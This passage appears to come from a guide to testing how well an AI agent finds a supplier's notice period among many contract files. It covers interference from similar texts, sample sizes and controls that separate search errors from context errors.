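In this example, adding neutral text lowers the score by 2 points, and making the text similar lowers it by another 12. Interference would be the main problem, so shortening the files would help less than separating them or labeling them better. If the neutral files had lowered the score to 85 percent and the similar ones to 84, the operator should cut the amount of text instead.

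To avoid ambiguity, the question should name the supplier and the exact filename, and no earlier file should give a different notice period for that supplier. The notice periods should be unusual numbers, so that copied answers stand out. The operator should start a new session for every run and save the full text the model received.

The neutral files should be ordinary prose, such as reports on another subject, rather than blank space. Rotating which contract comes last also helps, in case one has an unusually clear notice clause.

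The operator would need about 95 independent questions in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 96 to 84 percent. Detecting the drop from 98 to 96 percent would take more than 1,100. Asking the same questions in every condition can reduce these numbers, but asking one question a hundred times mostly measures how consistently the agent answers it.

The operator can run the test once with all the files already in the context and once with the agent searching for them itself. If similar contracts lower accuracy only when the agent searches, the search is probably the cause. In a third run, the operator could replace the other suppliers' contracts with old drafts of the signed contract and ask for the notice period in the signed one, to see whether the agent confuses drafts more often than suppliers.
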